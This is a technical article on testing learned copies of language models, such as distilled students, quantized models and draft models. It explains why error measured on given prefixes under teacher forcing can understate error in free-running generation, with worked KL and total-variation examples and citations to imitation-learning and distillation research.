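# Testing a learned copy of a model: error on given prefixes and error on the prefixes it generates

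## Copies of a language model and the text they are tested on

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Engineers and researchers often train a second model to imitate one they already have, usually because the original costs too much to run or is too opaque to study. Sometimes the model instead imitates a population of human users or drivers, who are not available on demand. Before relying on the copy, they test it, usually by checking its predictions at each point in existing text. When the copy is in use, however, it generates text itself, so its input includes its own earlier output.

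### One token at a time

Language models read and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prefix is everything before the next prediction, which is the prompt plus any tokens generated so far. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the prefix is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

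To turn such predictions into text, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities. (It can instead take the most probable token each time, which is called greedy decoding.) If the program draws "all", it appends "all" to the prefix and runs the network again on "So long and thanks for all". Now "the" is the most probable next token, with probability 0.77. The program repeats these steps until it draws a special token that marks the end of the text. This procedure is called autoregressive generation.

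The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at its steps, so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a passage of T tokens y₁ to y_T,

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Each output becomes part of the condition on the right of the bar at every later step. If the model had drawn "that", which happens 8% of the time, every later prediction would have started from "So long and thanks for that", and the text would probably have continued differently.

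### Kinds of copy

Call the original the system, written p, and its learned approximation the surrogate, written q. Surrogates come in several kinds.

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the predictions of a stronger teacher model. The practice is now common in industry. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) names Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 as recent models whose developers used a form of distillation in the later stages of training.

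Quantization keeps the network but stores its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Other compression methods delete weights or whole layers. Both approaches change the model's predictions somewhat, so *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) treats a low-bit model as a student that needs training from a teacher model.

A simulator takes the place of people. For example, one model might simulate a customer so that a company can test its chatbot, and another might predict how other cars on a road will move.

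The last kind of copy is used to explain the original model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a language model's multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that do much of the computation inside each layer, with a component trained to reproduce their outputs. The component is built from "features", units that a person can often interpret, and only a few of them are active at a time. They study the resulting "replacement model" as a proxy for the original, but warn that it may reach the same outputs by different mechanisms.

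For all of these, an error means that the copy differs from the system it copies, whether or not that system is right. A student that repeats its teacher's wrong answer has made no error in this sense. The distinction matters in practice because a teacher can be a poor guide on text that a student generated, a problem Gan and colleagues set out to fix.

### One sentence, run both ways

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) includes the example sentence "I took a long walk". Suppose the system wrote this sentence and we want to know how well the surrogate does. We can run the surrogate in two ways, shown here with made-up probabilities.

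| Step | Prefix, teacher forcing | Surrogate's probability for the recorded next word | Prefix, one free run | Word drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | took: 0.2 | I | took |
| 2 | I took | a: 0.5 | I took | a |
| 3 | I took a | long: 0.6 | I took a | walk |
| 4 | I took a long | walk: 0.5 | I took a walk | yesterday |

The second and third columns show teacher forcing. At each step the tester feeds in the recorded words so far and notes the probability the surrogate gave to the next recorded word. At step 3 the surrogate put 0.4 on "walk", which worsens its score for that step only, because the next prefix contains "long" whatever the surrogate predicted.

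Perplexity, the most common score for a language model, is calculated from a run of this kind. The product of the four probabilities is 0.03, and the perplexity is the inverse fourth root of that, about 2.4. On average, the surrogate was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.4 equally likely words.

In the last two columns the surrogate is free running, meaning that the program draws from the surrogate's own predictions and appends each draw to the prefix. At step 3 it draws "walk", so the prefix at step 4 does not appear in the recorded sentence.

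Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, describe running on given text and running on generated text as two modes of one network. The modes share the same weights and differ only in the source of their inputs. They credit the term "teacher forcing" to a 1989 paper by Ronald Williams and David Zipser, who used it for a way of training recurrent networks, which dominated text generation before transformers. Teacher forcing is still the standard way to train a language model, and the same procedure without the weight updates can be used to test one.

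Free running creates a difficulty that teacher forcing does not, because once the model's words differ from the recorded text, the next recorded word may no longer be the right target. Ranzato and colleagues gave an example of this when they criticized a training method that fed the model some of its own words but still took the targets from the recorded text. If the recorded sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has produced "I took a walk", the method trains the model to add a second "walk", because that is the fifth word of the record. To score a free run properly, the tester has to give the new prefix to the system being copied and see what it would predict next. This is fairly easy when that system is a teacher model on the same cluster, but it may be impossible when the system is a person who was once recorded talking to a chatbot.

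### Measuring the distance between two predictions

A tester who has access to the system can compare the system's whole prediction with the surrogate's, rather than looking only at the word that came next. In a simplified example, only two tokens can follow the prefix "I took a".

| | long | walk |
|---|---|---|
| System p | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Surrogate q | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Total variation is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. Here it is 0.3, for either "long" or "walk". For any number of tokens, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. It ranges from 0, for identical predictions, to 1, for predictions that have no token in common. If we draw one token from each distribution and coordinate the draws to make them match as often as possible, the two tokens differ 30% of the time.

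KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is an average of log ratios, and it comes in two directions. Forward KL averages over the system's predictions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}\approx 0.3649-0.1386=0.2263.$$

Reverse KL averages over the surrogate's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1}\approx -0.2433+0.5545=0.3112.$$

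The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. Reverse KL is larger here because it weights each token by how often the surrogate produces it, and this surrogate produces "walk" four times as often as the system does. A surrogate that put everything on "long" and nothing on "walk" would have a total variation of just 0.1 and a reverse KL of about 0.105, but its forward KL would be infinite, since the system sometimes produces "walk" and the surrogate never would. A reported "small error" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the three measures it refers to. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is never more than the square root of half the KL divergence in either direction. In the example with 0.6 and 0.4, forward KL gives an upper bound of 0.336 on the total variation, which is 0.3.

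*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows how forward KL is related to the ordinary training loss. Teacher-forced training minimises the average negative log probability of the next recorded token. This loss equals forward KL plus a term that depends only on the system, so minimising either one leads to the same model. For the p above, the extra term is 0.325 nats, so a perfect copy would have a forward KL of zero and a loss of 0.325 nats.

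Reverse KL suits a different setup, in which the student generates text and the teacher scores it. Gan and colleagues use it this way. Because reverse KL averages over the student's own tokens, they can compare the log probabilities that the two models gave each token the student sampled.

The direction of KL does not determine the source of the prefixes. Arora and colleagues, for instance, compute forward KL on contexts that their model generated. Whichever distance the tester picks, its value at a single prefix is the per-step error, and the tester still has to choose which prefixes to average over.

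### Where the problem was first described

The difficulty is older than large language models, and its classic treatment comes from imitation learning, where a program learns to steer or play a game from an expert's demonstrations. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that people usually treated this as a standard supervised problem, even though it violates the assumption that training and test inputs come independently from the same distribution. The learned program's actions help determine what it encounters next. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, one of their two test cases, a learner that takes a bend too wide may soon face a view of the track that no demonstration contains, and may then err again. They proved that in the worst case such errors compound.

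Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) then proposed a remedy, DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner acts, the expert records what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the next round of training includes those situations. They also cite a 2006 example by Matti Kääriäinen that showed the effect in sequence prediction, where a model trained on correct previous outputs then had to use its own.

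The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Arora and colleagues apply this to text by treating the prefix as the state and the next token as the action, so that appending the token produces the next state. Data are on-policy if the policy under study generated them and off-policy if something else did. A surrogate's off-policy error is its average per-step error on prefixes it did not generate, and its on-policy error is the same average on prefixes it generated in free running.

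Researchers working on sequence models raised the same worry in 2015. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) observed that an early mistake is fed back into the network as input and can grow quickly, because the network may then be in a state it never met in training. They proposed choosing at random, at every training step, whether to feed in the true previous token or one from the model, and choosing the model's more often as training went on. This kind of method could end up teaching "walk walk". A few months later, Ranzato and colleagues named the problem "exposure bias", because in training the model is exposed only to the data and never to its own predictions. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) described the problem most plainly, saying that the model is given real prefixes in training but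 synthetic prefixes in use.

*Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) still uses the term for students that learn from teacher-written text, and *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) traces the line of work from DAgger to today's language models. Arora and colleagues describe an active debate about how much harm the mismatch does. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue that learning from recorded demonstrations alone has less of a disadvantage than the earlier theory suggested.

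Most of this work is about how to train a better copy. Someone who already has a copy, and has scored it on text it did not generate, has a narrower problem. They need to know what they can infer from a good score on given prefixes about how the copy will behave when it generates its own prefixes.

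## Which error is measured and on whose prefixes

A surrogate's "on-policy error" may refer to any of three quantities. Each depends on text the surrogate generated, but the same surrogate can do well on one and badly on another.

### Steps, sequences and outcomes

The on-policy error defined above averages over single steps, so it compares what the two models would do next from the same prefix. It does not measure whether the system would ever have reached that prefix.

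A sequence-level distance compares how often the two models produce each complete text. An outcome difference compares the two models on some property of their finished texts, such as the share of maths problems solved or the share of simulated drives that end in a collision.

The total variation between two models' distributions over whole responses limits how much the probability of any outcome can differ between them. If it is 0.05, their accuracies differ by at most five percentage points. But two models with the same accuracy can still have a sequence-level total variation of 1 if they word every answer differently.

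The per-step average gives no such guarantee. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, studied students that generate text and learn from a teacher's predictions on it. One student kept repeating the sentence "You are a helpful assistant". After enough repetitions the teacher also predicted another one, so the models' top choices always agreed and the median KL divergence fell to 0.0004 nats. During training, the share of responses containing loops rose from 16.8% to about 48%. When the teacher was given a prefix in which a loop had already started, it continued the loop in 93% of cases under greedy decoding.

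Adding up the steps instead of averaging them would make this failure easier to see. Suppose that the teacher, generating its own text, would loop in 1% of responses (an invented figure), against the student's 48%. Sorting responses into "loop" and "no loop" can only lower the KL divergence, so the reverse KL between whole responses is at least

$$0.48\ln\frac{0.48}{0.01}+0.52\ln\frac{0.52}{0.99}\approx 1.52\text{ nats}.$$

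That divergence is large, but averaged over a 10,000-token response, it could be as little as 0.00015 nats per token, which would make the copy look almost perfect.

Outcomes can also differ a lot between surrogates with the same average error. *Looped Latent Attention* (O'Neill and Reid, 2026) compresses the memory in which a language model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens. The model runs the same block of layers several times ("loops"), and the paper compares compression across loops, attention heads and layers. The table gives the forward KL from the original model under teacher forcing and the accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which the original model's accuracy was 0.794.

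| Compression | Memory reduction | Forward KL | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across loops | 4× | 0.059 | 0.800 |
| Across heads | 4× | 0.122 | 0.522 |
| Across heads | 5.33× | 0.123 | 0.180 |
| Across loops | 21.33× | 0.128 | 0.740 |
| Across layers | 4× | 0.267 | 0.660 |

At a KL of roughly 0.12 to 0.13, accuracy ranges from 0.18 to 0.74. Compressing across layers gives twice the KL of compressing across heads, but the resulting model solves more problems. KL is measured on given text and accuracy on text the model generates, so the table cannot show how much of this mismatch comes from the change of prefixes and how much from comparing a distance with an outcome.

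### Three sources of prefixes

The prefixes for a test can come from a fixed corpus, from the system or from the surrogate. A fixed corpus takes the least work because it requires no generation. The tester has to generate text from the system only once and can reuse it for every surrogate. With text from the surrogate, the tester has to generate it again for each new version and needs access to the system to get its predictions on that text.

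The corpus is a sample from the system if the system is the population of people who wrote it, but not if the system is a chatbot and the corpus is Wikipedia. Similarly, *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) treats ordinary pretraining as distillation from an implicit teacher, which is whatever process produced the internet text.

The choice of prefixes is separate from the choice of distance. For any source r and any per-step distance d, the summed error over T steps is

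$$E_r(d)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim r}\Big[d\big(p(\cdot\mid y_{<t}),\,q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where y_{<t} is the prefix before step t. Dividing by T gives the average. With three sources and two directions of KL there are already six possible numbers, and only two of them are always equal to a KL divergence between whole sequences.

### The chain rule for KL divergence

To see which two, start with the probability of a whole text under each model. Each is a product over steps, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum:

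$$\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{p(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

Now average both sides over texts drawn from the system. The left side becomes the forward KL between the two distributions over whole texts. On the right, term t depends only on the prefix and on token t, so everything after token t drops out. Hold the prefix fixed and average over the next token, which also comes from the system. The result is the forward KL at that prefix. Then average over the prefixes:

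$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)_{\text{whole texts}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Swapping p and q throughout shows that the reverse KL summed over the surrogate's prefixes equals the reverse KL between whole texts. Both identities hold only if the prefix and the next token come from the same distribution. Zucchet and Linderman point out that choosing a sequence-level KL therefore also determines whose prefixes to use.

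We can extend the previous section's example by one word. After "I took a", the system gives "long" 0.9 and "walk" 0.1, while the surrogate gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The two models agree perfectly after "I took a long". After "I took a walk", the system gives "yesterday" and "home" 0.5 each, while the surrogate gives them 0.9 and 0.1. At that prefix, the forward KL is 0.511 and the reverse KL is 0.368. The system reaches it 10% of the time and the surrogate 40%. The forward KL after "I took a" is 0.226, so the sum on the system's prefixes is 0.226 + 0.1 × 0.511 = 0.277. The table gives the sums for both KL directions and each source of prefixes, including an invented corpus in which "walk" follows "I took a" half the time.

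| Source of prefixes | Forward KL, summed | Reverse KL, summed |
|---|---|---|
| System | **0.277** | 0.348 |
| Surrogate | 0.431 | **0.458** |
| Corpus | 0.482 | 0.495 |

The numbers in bold are the KL divergences between the two distributions over whole continuations. So the same two models can have an "error" anywhere from 0.277 to 0.495 nats.

The mixed pairings, 0.348 and 0.431, are still sensible measures of error because they are never negative and are zero only if the surrogate copies the system perfectly. But they are not KL divergences between whole texts, so a tester cannot use them in Pinsker's inequality to bound the difference in outcomes, as one can with 0.277 or 0.458.

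Some researchers train on mixed pairings. For example, *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes a variant of on-policy distillation that uses forward KL on the student's prefixes. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained students on all four combinations of prefix source (teacher or student) and KL direction. Their main experiments used 8-billion-parameter teachers and 1-billion-parameter students. Averaged over three reasoning tasks, forward KL gave 71–73% accuracy whichever model supplied the prefixes, while reverse KL gave 35–72%, depending on the prefixes and the learning rate. So a mixed pairing can work as well as a matched one, at least for training.

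Piskorz and colleagues give another reason why the matched pairings are usual. A tester who keeps only the log ratio for the token drawn can estimate only forward KL from the system's tokens and only reverse KL from the surrogate's. With both models' full predictions, the tester can compute either direction on any text.

The identity holds only if the prefixes are sampled from the same probabilities that the test compares. It fails if the tester samples the system at a low temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier, but scores it at the normal temperature. The averaging method also matters when responses differ in length. Suppose one response has 10 tokens and a summed error of 1 nat, and another has 1,000 tokens and a summed error of 10 nats. The mean sum is 5.5 nats per response. Dividing each sum by its response's length and then averaging, as Piskorz and colleagues do in their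 training loss, gives 0.055 nats per token, while dividing the total error by the total number of tokens gives 0.011. Multiplying 0.055 by the mean length of 505 tokens gives almost 28 nats per response, about five times the correct 5.5.

The chain rule also gives a better estimate of a sequence-level KL. Nobody can compute this KL exactly for two large models, because the sum runs over every possible text. The obvious method is to draw texts from the system and average the log ratio of their probabilities under the system and the surrogate. This is correct on average but noisy, and it can come out negative. In the example, the continuation "walk yesterday" has probability 0.05 under the system and 0.36 under the surrogate, for a log ratio of −1.97. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, instead compute the exact KL at every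 prefix of the sampled text and add these up. For any continuation that starts with "walk", this gives 0.226 + 0.511 = 0.737. They proved that the variance of their estimate is never higher than that of the obvious method.

Total variation has no chain rule. In the example, the total variation between whole continuations is 0.31, but the per-step values add up to 0.34 on the system's prefixes and 0.46 on the surrogate's.

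### The prefixes a surrogate meets in use

Which of these numbers matters depends on what the surrogate is for. A distilled student that replaces its teacher generates from the user's prompt and its own earlier output, so it runs on its own prefixes. A simulated customer runs on conversations in which the chatbot wrote every other turn. If a researcher uses an interpretable copy only to explain text that the original model has already produced, the copy runs only on the original's prefixes.

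In speculative decoding, a surrogate generates text but still receives the system's prefixes. The method speeds up a large model by using a small "draft" model to propose several tokens, which the large model scores in a single pass. This is faster than having the large model generate them one by one. The program then goes through the proposals in order and accepts each token v with probability min(1, p(v)/q(v)), where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the large model and the draft model give to v. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens for which p(v) > q(v), with probability proportional to p(v) − q(v).

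In the running example, the draft model proposes "long" 60% of the time, and the program always accepts it. The draft model proposes "walk" the other 40% of the time, and the program accepts a quarter of these proposals. In the remaining 30% of cases, the program rejects "walk" and replaces it with "long". The output is therefore "long" 90% of the time and "walk" 10% of the time, which exactly matches the large model's probabilities. Running on its own, the draft model would reach "I took a walk" 40% of the time, but here it has to continue from that prefix only 10% of the time.

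The rejection rate of 0.3 is the total variation at that step. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved in general, in *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm*, that the expected number of rejections is the sum of the per-step total variations, averaged over the large model's prefixes. For the two-word example, the expected number is the 0.34 computed above. In a simulation with 50 tokens, their formula gave 16.41 rejections, and the average over simulated runs converged to that number. If the draft model takes no time to run and each rejection requires one pass of the large model, the speed-up is 50/16.41, or about 3.

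For this use, then, the right test uses the system's own text. A test on the draft model's free-running text would give 0.46 expected rejections in the example, about a third too many. But the system's output follows the large model only under the exact acceptance rule. *VIA-SD* (2026) also describes "lossy" versions with an adjustable tolerance, which break this match by accepting tokens that the exact rule would reject.

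There is a further complication for engineers who want to know how many tokens the large model will accept per round. Tian (2026), in *REAL Loss*, pointed out that the second token of a draft matters only if the first one survived, and the surviving prefixes follow neither model. In one of Tian's examples, the large model gives A and B probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and the draft model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. A is proposed and accepted with probability 0.4, and B with probability 0.2. Two thirds of the surviving prefixes are therefore A, compared with 40% under the large model and 80% under the draft. (Replacements bring B back up to 0.6 in the final output, but they start a new round.)

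Text from the large model is still usable here if each token gets a weight of min(1, q/p), which is 1 for A and 1/3 for B. Without the weights, a change to the draft model can increase the true number of accepted tokens but lower the estimate, as Tian's example shows. The practical effect was modest. With a recent Qwen model as the large model, a draft model trained with the correct weights produced 4.79 tokens per round, compared with 4.72 for one trained on an unweighted objective.

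### One approximation, two measurements

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) report error on both fixed text and generated text. They started with a large table of a language model's logits, which are its scores for possible next tokens before conversion to probabilities. Each row is a "history" (a piece of text that serves as a prompt), and each column combines a "future" (a possible continuation) with a candidate next token. The entry is the logit for that token after the history and the future. They asked whether a low-rank table, in which every row is a mixture of a few basic rows, comes close to the real one.

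The main experiments used histories and futures cut from Wikipedia articles, up to 10,000 of each, and paired every history with every future. The error was the forward KL between the model's predictions and the low-rank ones, averaged over all pairs. For OLMo-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, this error fell roughly as a power of the rank for ranks from 5 to 500. It followed a similar power law for smaller tables of pairs, with up to 16 times fewer entries.

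This average is an off-policy error on rather unusual prefixes. Each history and future come from different articles, so neither a person nor the model would be likely to write most of the combined texts. The KL also covers only the model's 50 most likely tokens after each future, and the low-rank table was scored on the same entries it was fitted to. The result is good evidence that the model's predictions have a simple structure across a wide range of artificial contexts, and the stable power law gives some reason to expect the same in larger tables. It cannot give an error for generated text, because the low-rank table has no entries for new histories or futures and so cannot generate text on its own.

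Golowich and colleagues built a procedure called LinGen to generate text. It first expresses a target prompt as a weighted combination of other histories, choosing the weights so that the predictions match over a set of futures. At each step, it runs the original model on each history followed by the tokens generated so far, combines the logits with the same weights, and draws the next token. They tested LinGen with the smaller OLMo-1b on 50 target prompts, generating five 15-token continuations of each. At every position, they measured the KL divergence between LinGen's prediction and the original model's prediction from the target prompt followed by LinGen's tokens. They averaged this over the 250 generations and also reported the total over the 15 positions.

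Here the prefixes come from the surrogate, and a remark in the paper's appendix shows that the error is reverse KL. This direction matches the source of the prefixes, so the total estimates the reverse KL between whole 15-token continuations, averaged over the prompts. Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the probability of any property of the continuation can differ between the model and the surrogate. For instance, a total of 0.5 nats would limit the average difference to 0.5, while a total of 2 nats or more would give no limit.

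In one comparison, Golowich and colleagues chose the weights using only the predictions immediately after each history, with no futures. In the generation test, this version did well on the first token and much worse on later ones, so checking only the first token would have missed the failure. LinGen itself did very well on the first token, and after that it generally improved at later positions. Golowich and colleagues explain that later predictions depend more on the recent tokens, which the original model reads directly at every step. A distilled student has no access to its teacher while it generates, so LinGen is an unusually favourable case.

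Golowich and colleagues also tried a harder version in which they shuffled the tokens of all the histories and futures into nonsense before choosing the weights. The errors on generated text were mostly larger than without shuffling, but still smaller than those of the baselines, which included an earlier training checkpoint of the same model. So weights fitted on meaningless text carried over to real text to a useful degree, though this was shown experimentally and only for this model and these prompts. They also prove a bound that links the fitting error to the generation error under an extra condition on the futures, but they say it is too loose to apply directly.

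The generation result covers 15 tokens after Wikipedia-style prompts. Because it is a reverse KL, it gives little information about continuations that the model sometimes produces and LinGen almost never does. Such continuations could make the forward KL much larger.

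## Why a small error on given prefixes does not bound the error in free running

The researchers behind LinGen measured its error on text that it had generated itself. For most surrogates there is only an off-policy figure, and it is tempting to reason from it like this:

1. On the test prefixes, the surrogate's predictions are close to the system's on average.
2. In use, the surrogate will meet similar prefixes.
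3. So its predictions will be close to the system's in use as well.

The tester has measured only the copy's average error on given prefixes. If this is small, the average error on the prefixes the copy generates is also small, provided the two kinds of prefixes have nearly the same distribution. For an error that runs from 0 to 1, such as total variation, the two averages differ by at most the total variation between the two distributions of prefixes.

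The second premise fails because the test prefixes may not resemble those in free running. The surrogate generates most of its own prefixes in free running, so the resemblance depends on how it behaves there, which is what the tester wanted to find out. Accepting the premise because the surrogate scored well on the test therefore assumes the conclusion.

How much can go wrong depends on where the test prefixes came from and on whether the error measure has an upper limit.

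### Test prefixes from an unrelated corpus

Suppose a company distils its customer-service chatbot and compares the copy with the original on Wikipedia articles. The copy's predictions on prefixes that never occur in those articles don't affect the off-policy error. The copy could therefore match the original on every article and have nothing in common with it on complaints about late parcels. Its off-policy error would then be 0, but its error in use would be 1 from the first token, because the customer's message is already outside the corpus. The off-policy error therefore doesn't bound the error in use, even for a horizon of one step.

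Real corpora rarely exclude a kind of text completely, but errors on a rare kind can still barely affect the average. If customer-service conversations supply one test prefix in a thousand and the copy is entirely wrong on all of those prefixes, they add only 0.001 to the average error.

Machine-learning theorists call this problem domain adaptation, where a model learns from one distribution of inputs and has to work on another. They often assume "covariate shift", meaning that the inputs change but the right answer to any given input stays the same. A surrogate's test always satisfies this assumption, because the right answer at a prefix is whatever the system predicts, and the system does not change between test and use. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved that learning can still fail under covariate shift unless the two input distributions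 are also similar and some available model does well on both. Their theorems concern learning rather than testing, but testing faces the same obstacle, since data from one region do not constrain a model's behaviour in another.

### A surrogate that leaves the path

The test error gives a bound on the error in free running if the system supplies the test prefixes and the error measure has an upper limit. The system and surrogate start from the same prompt, so there is no shift at the first step. After that, the surrogate can move away from the system's text only by making errors of the kind the test measures. The bound loosens as the text gets longer, and a simple example shows how quickly the error itself can grow.

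Suppose a system writes the token A after every prefix, so its text is always a string of As. While the prefix contains only As, the surrogate gives A probability 0.99 and B probability 0.01. Once the surrogate draws a B, it writes B forever, although the system would still write A.

This surrogate looks excellent when tested on the system's text. Total variation is 0.01 at every step, forward KL is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, and perplexity is 1.01. The two models' top choices always agree.

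In free running, the surrogate is still on the path before step t with probability 0.99^(t−1). There its error is 0.01, and everywhere else it is 1. The expected error at step t is therefore

$$0.99^{t-1}\times 0.01+(1-0.99^{t-1})\times 1=1-0.99^{t},$$

and the average over T steps is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right)=1-\frac{99\,(1-0.99^{T})}{T}.$$

| Horizon T | Off-policy total variation | On-policy total variation | Chance of having left the path |
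|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.99996 |

Reverse KL would have revealed the problem. It is infinite on the same test text, because the surrogate sometimes writes B and the system never does. But language models hardly ever give a token a probability of exactly zero. If the system gave B a probability of one in a million on its own path, the reverse KL there would be about 0.08 nats, which few testers would find alarming.

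Imitation-learning papers use similar constructions. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) has one with two absorbing states, which the learner can enter but never leave. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the growth of the error to the learner's inability to recover after a mistake. Ross and colleagues bound the worst case when each step costs between 0 and 1. An error rate of ε on the expert's states can add at most T²ε to the total cost over T steps, or Tε per step. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 per step at T = 10. At T = 100 it reaches 1 per step, which is uninformative because the added cost per step can't exceed 1 anyway.

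A formula from Kääriäinen's 2006 example of the effect in sequence prediction gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 free-running steps, and about 475 in 1,000, for an error rate of 0.01 under teacher forcing. The formula is exact for a system that has two symbols and always repeats the previous one. The surrogate's first slip switches it to the wrong symbol and the next slip switches it back, so in the long run it is wrong half the time.

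These are mistakes relative to the recorded text. Given the surrogate's own prefix, the system would also repeat the wrong symbol, much as the teacher in the study by Yu and colleagues continued its student's loops. The on-policy total variation therefore stays at 0.01 throughout.

The decoding rule also affects the error in free running, but not the off-policy score. With greedy decoding, the surrogate in the AAAA example would always write A, so it would never leave the path.

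Arora and colleagues found a difference of this kind in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They used a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia text as a stand-in for the system and continued 20,000 prompts to a total length of up to 512 tokens each. The error accumulated almost quadratically with length. It exceeded the error of a run with no accumulation by 61% with greedy decoding and 39% with ordinary sampling. Greedy decoding made the problem worse in this model, the opposite of its effect in the AAAA example.

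*Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) tested the shift from teacher-written to student-written prefixes on 200 maths problems. Before training, the student wrote the first 32 to 256 tokens of each solution. After ordinary training on teacher-written solutions, it continued from these prefixes, and its excess error grew with the length of the prefix. These prefixes only approximate the ones the student would write after training.

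*How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) separated the shift from the per-token error. In on-policy distillation, the program that generates the student's text can differ slightly from the one that trains it. The experiment exaggerated this difference by adding noise to the generating program's weights, then measured the resulting error in the training update relative to the size of the correct update.

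| Noise level | Error from individual tokens | Error from shifted prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (training succeeded) | 0.198 | 0.098 |
| 0.325 (training failed) | 0.417 | 0.517 |

For a student that had not yet trained, the per-token part of the error roughly doubled, while the part due to shifted prefixes grew more than fivefold and became the larger of the two. After 200 training steps, the shifted-prefix part grew faster than the per-token part under only one of the two ways of splitting the error. The experiment measured errors in updates rather than in predictions, so it supports the general pattern but gives no rate that a tester could apply to another surrogate.

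### Errors with no upper limit

The bound for the AAAA example depends on the error never exceeding 1. KL divergence is unbounded, so a prefix that is rare in the system's text can add almost nothing to the average there but a very large amount in free running.

A two-step example shows this. At the first step, the system outputs B with probability one in a million and the surrogate with probability one in a thousand, so the reverse KL is 0.0059 nats. After any other token, the two models give the same probabilities. After B, the surrogate always outputs a token to which the system gives probability e^(−K), so the reverse KL at that prefix is K nats. This adds K/1,000,000 nats to the average second-step error on the system's prefixes, but K/1,000 nats on the surrogate's.

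| K, in nats | Summed reverse KL, system's prefixes | Summed reverse KL, surrogate's prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0060 | 0.106 |
| 1,000 | 0.0069 | 1.006 |
| 10,000 | 0.0159 | 10.006 |

The gap can be arbitrarily large even at a horizon of two, so no bound exists. If the system writes B another thousand times less often, the error at the first step rises by only 0.007 nats, and K can be a thousand times larger while contributing the same amount to the off-policy score.

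A single token in a real network will not have a K of 10,000, because the network's scores are finite. But K could reach 10,000 over a long response, for example from 1,000 tokens at 10 nats each. If a tester can prove a ceiling on the per-step error, the bounded case applies again, with that ceiling in place of 1.

A small forward KL on the system's text also does not bound its average over the surrogate's prefixes. In the AAAA example, forward KL is 0.01 nats per step on the system's text but infinite from the second step on in free running, because the surrogate gives A no probability after a B. Arora and colleagues applied the T²ε limit to an error measured in forward KL, but the original theorem covers only costs between 0 and 1. At T = 100 the limit would be about 100 nats, which this surrogate exceeds. The near-quadratic growth that Arora and colleagues measured on GPT-2 does not depend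 on the limit, so that result still holds.

### Two surrogates with the same score

A second surrogate shows that, in tests on the system's own text, no other statistic does better than the average, including the worst single step or any mixture of KL and total variation.

The returning surrogate makes the same predictions as the surrogate from the AAAA example (the stuck surrogate) while the prefix contains only As: 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B. After a B, it writes A with certainty from then on, as the system would. Its error is 0.01 until it first writes B and 0 afterwards, so its on-policy average error is (1 − 0.99^T)/T.

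| Surrogate | Off-policy total variation | On-policy, T = 100 | On-policy, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Returning | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

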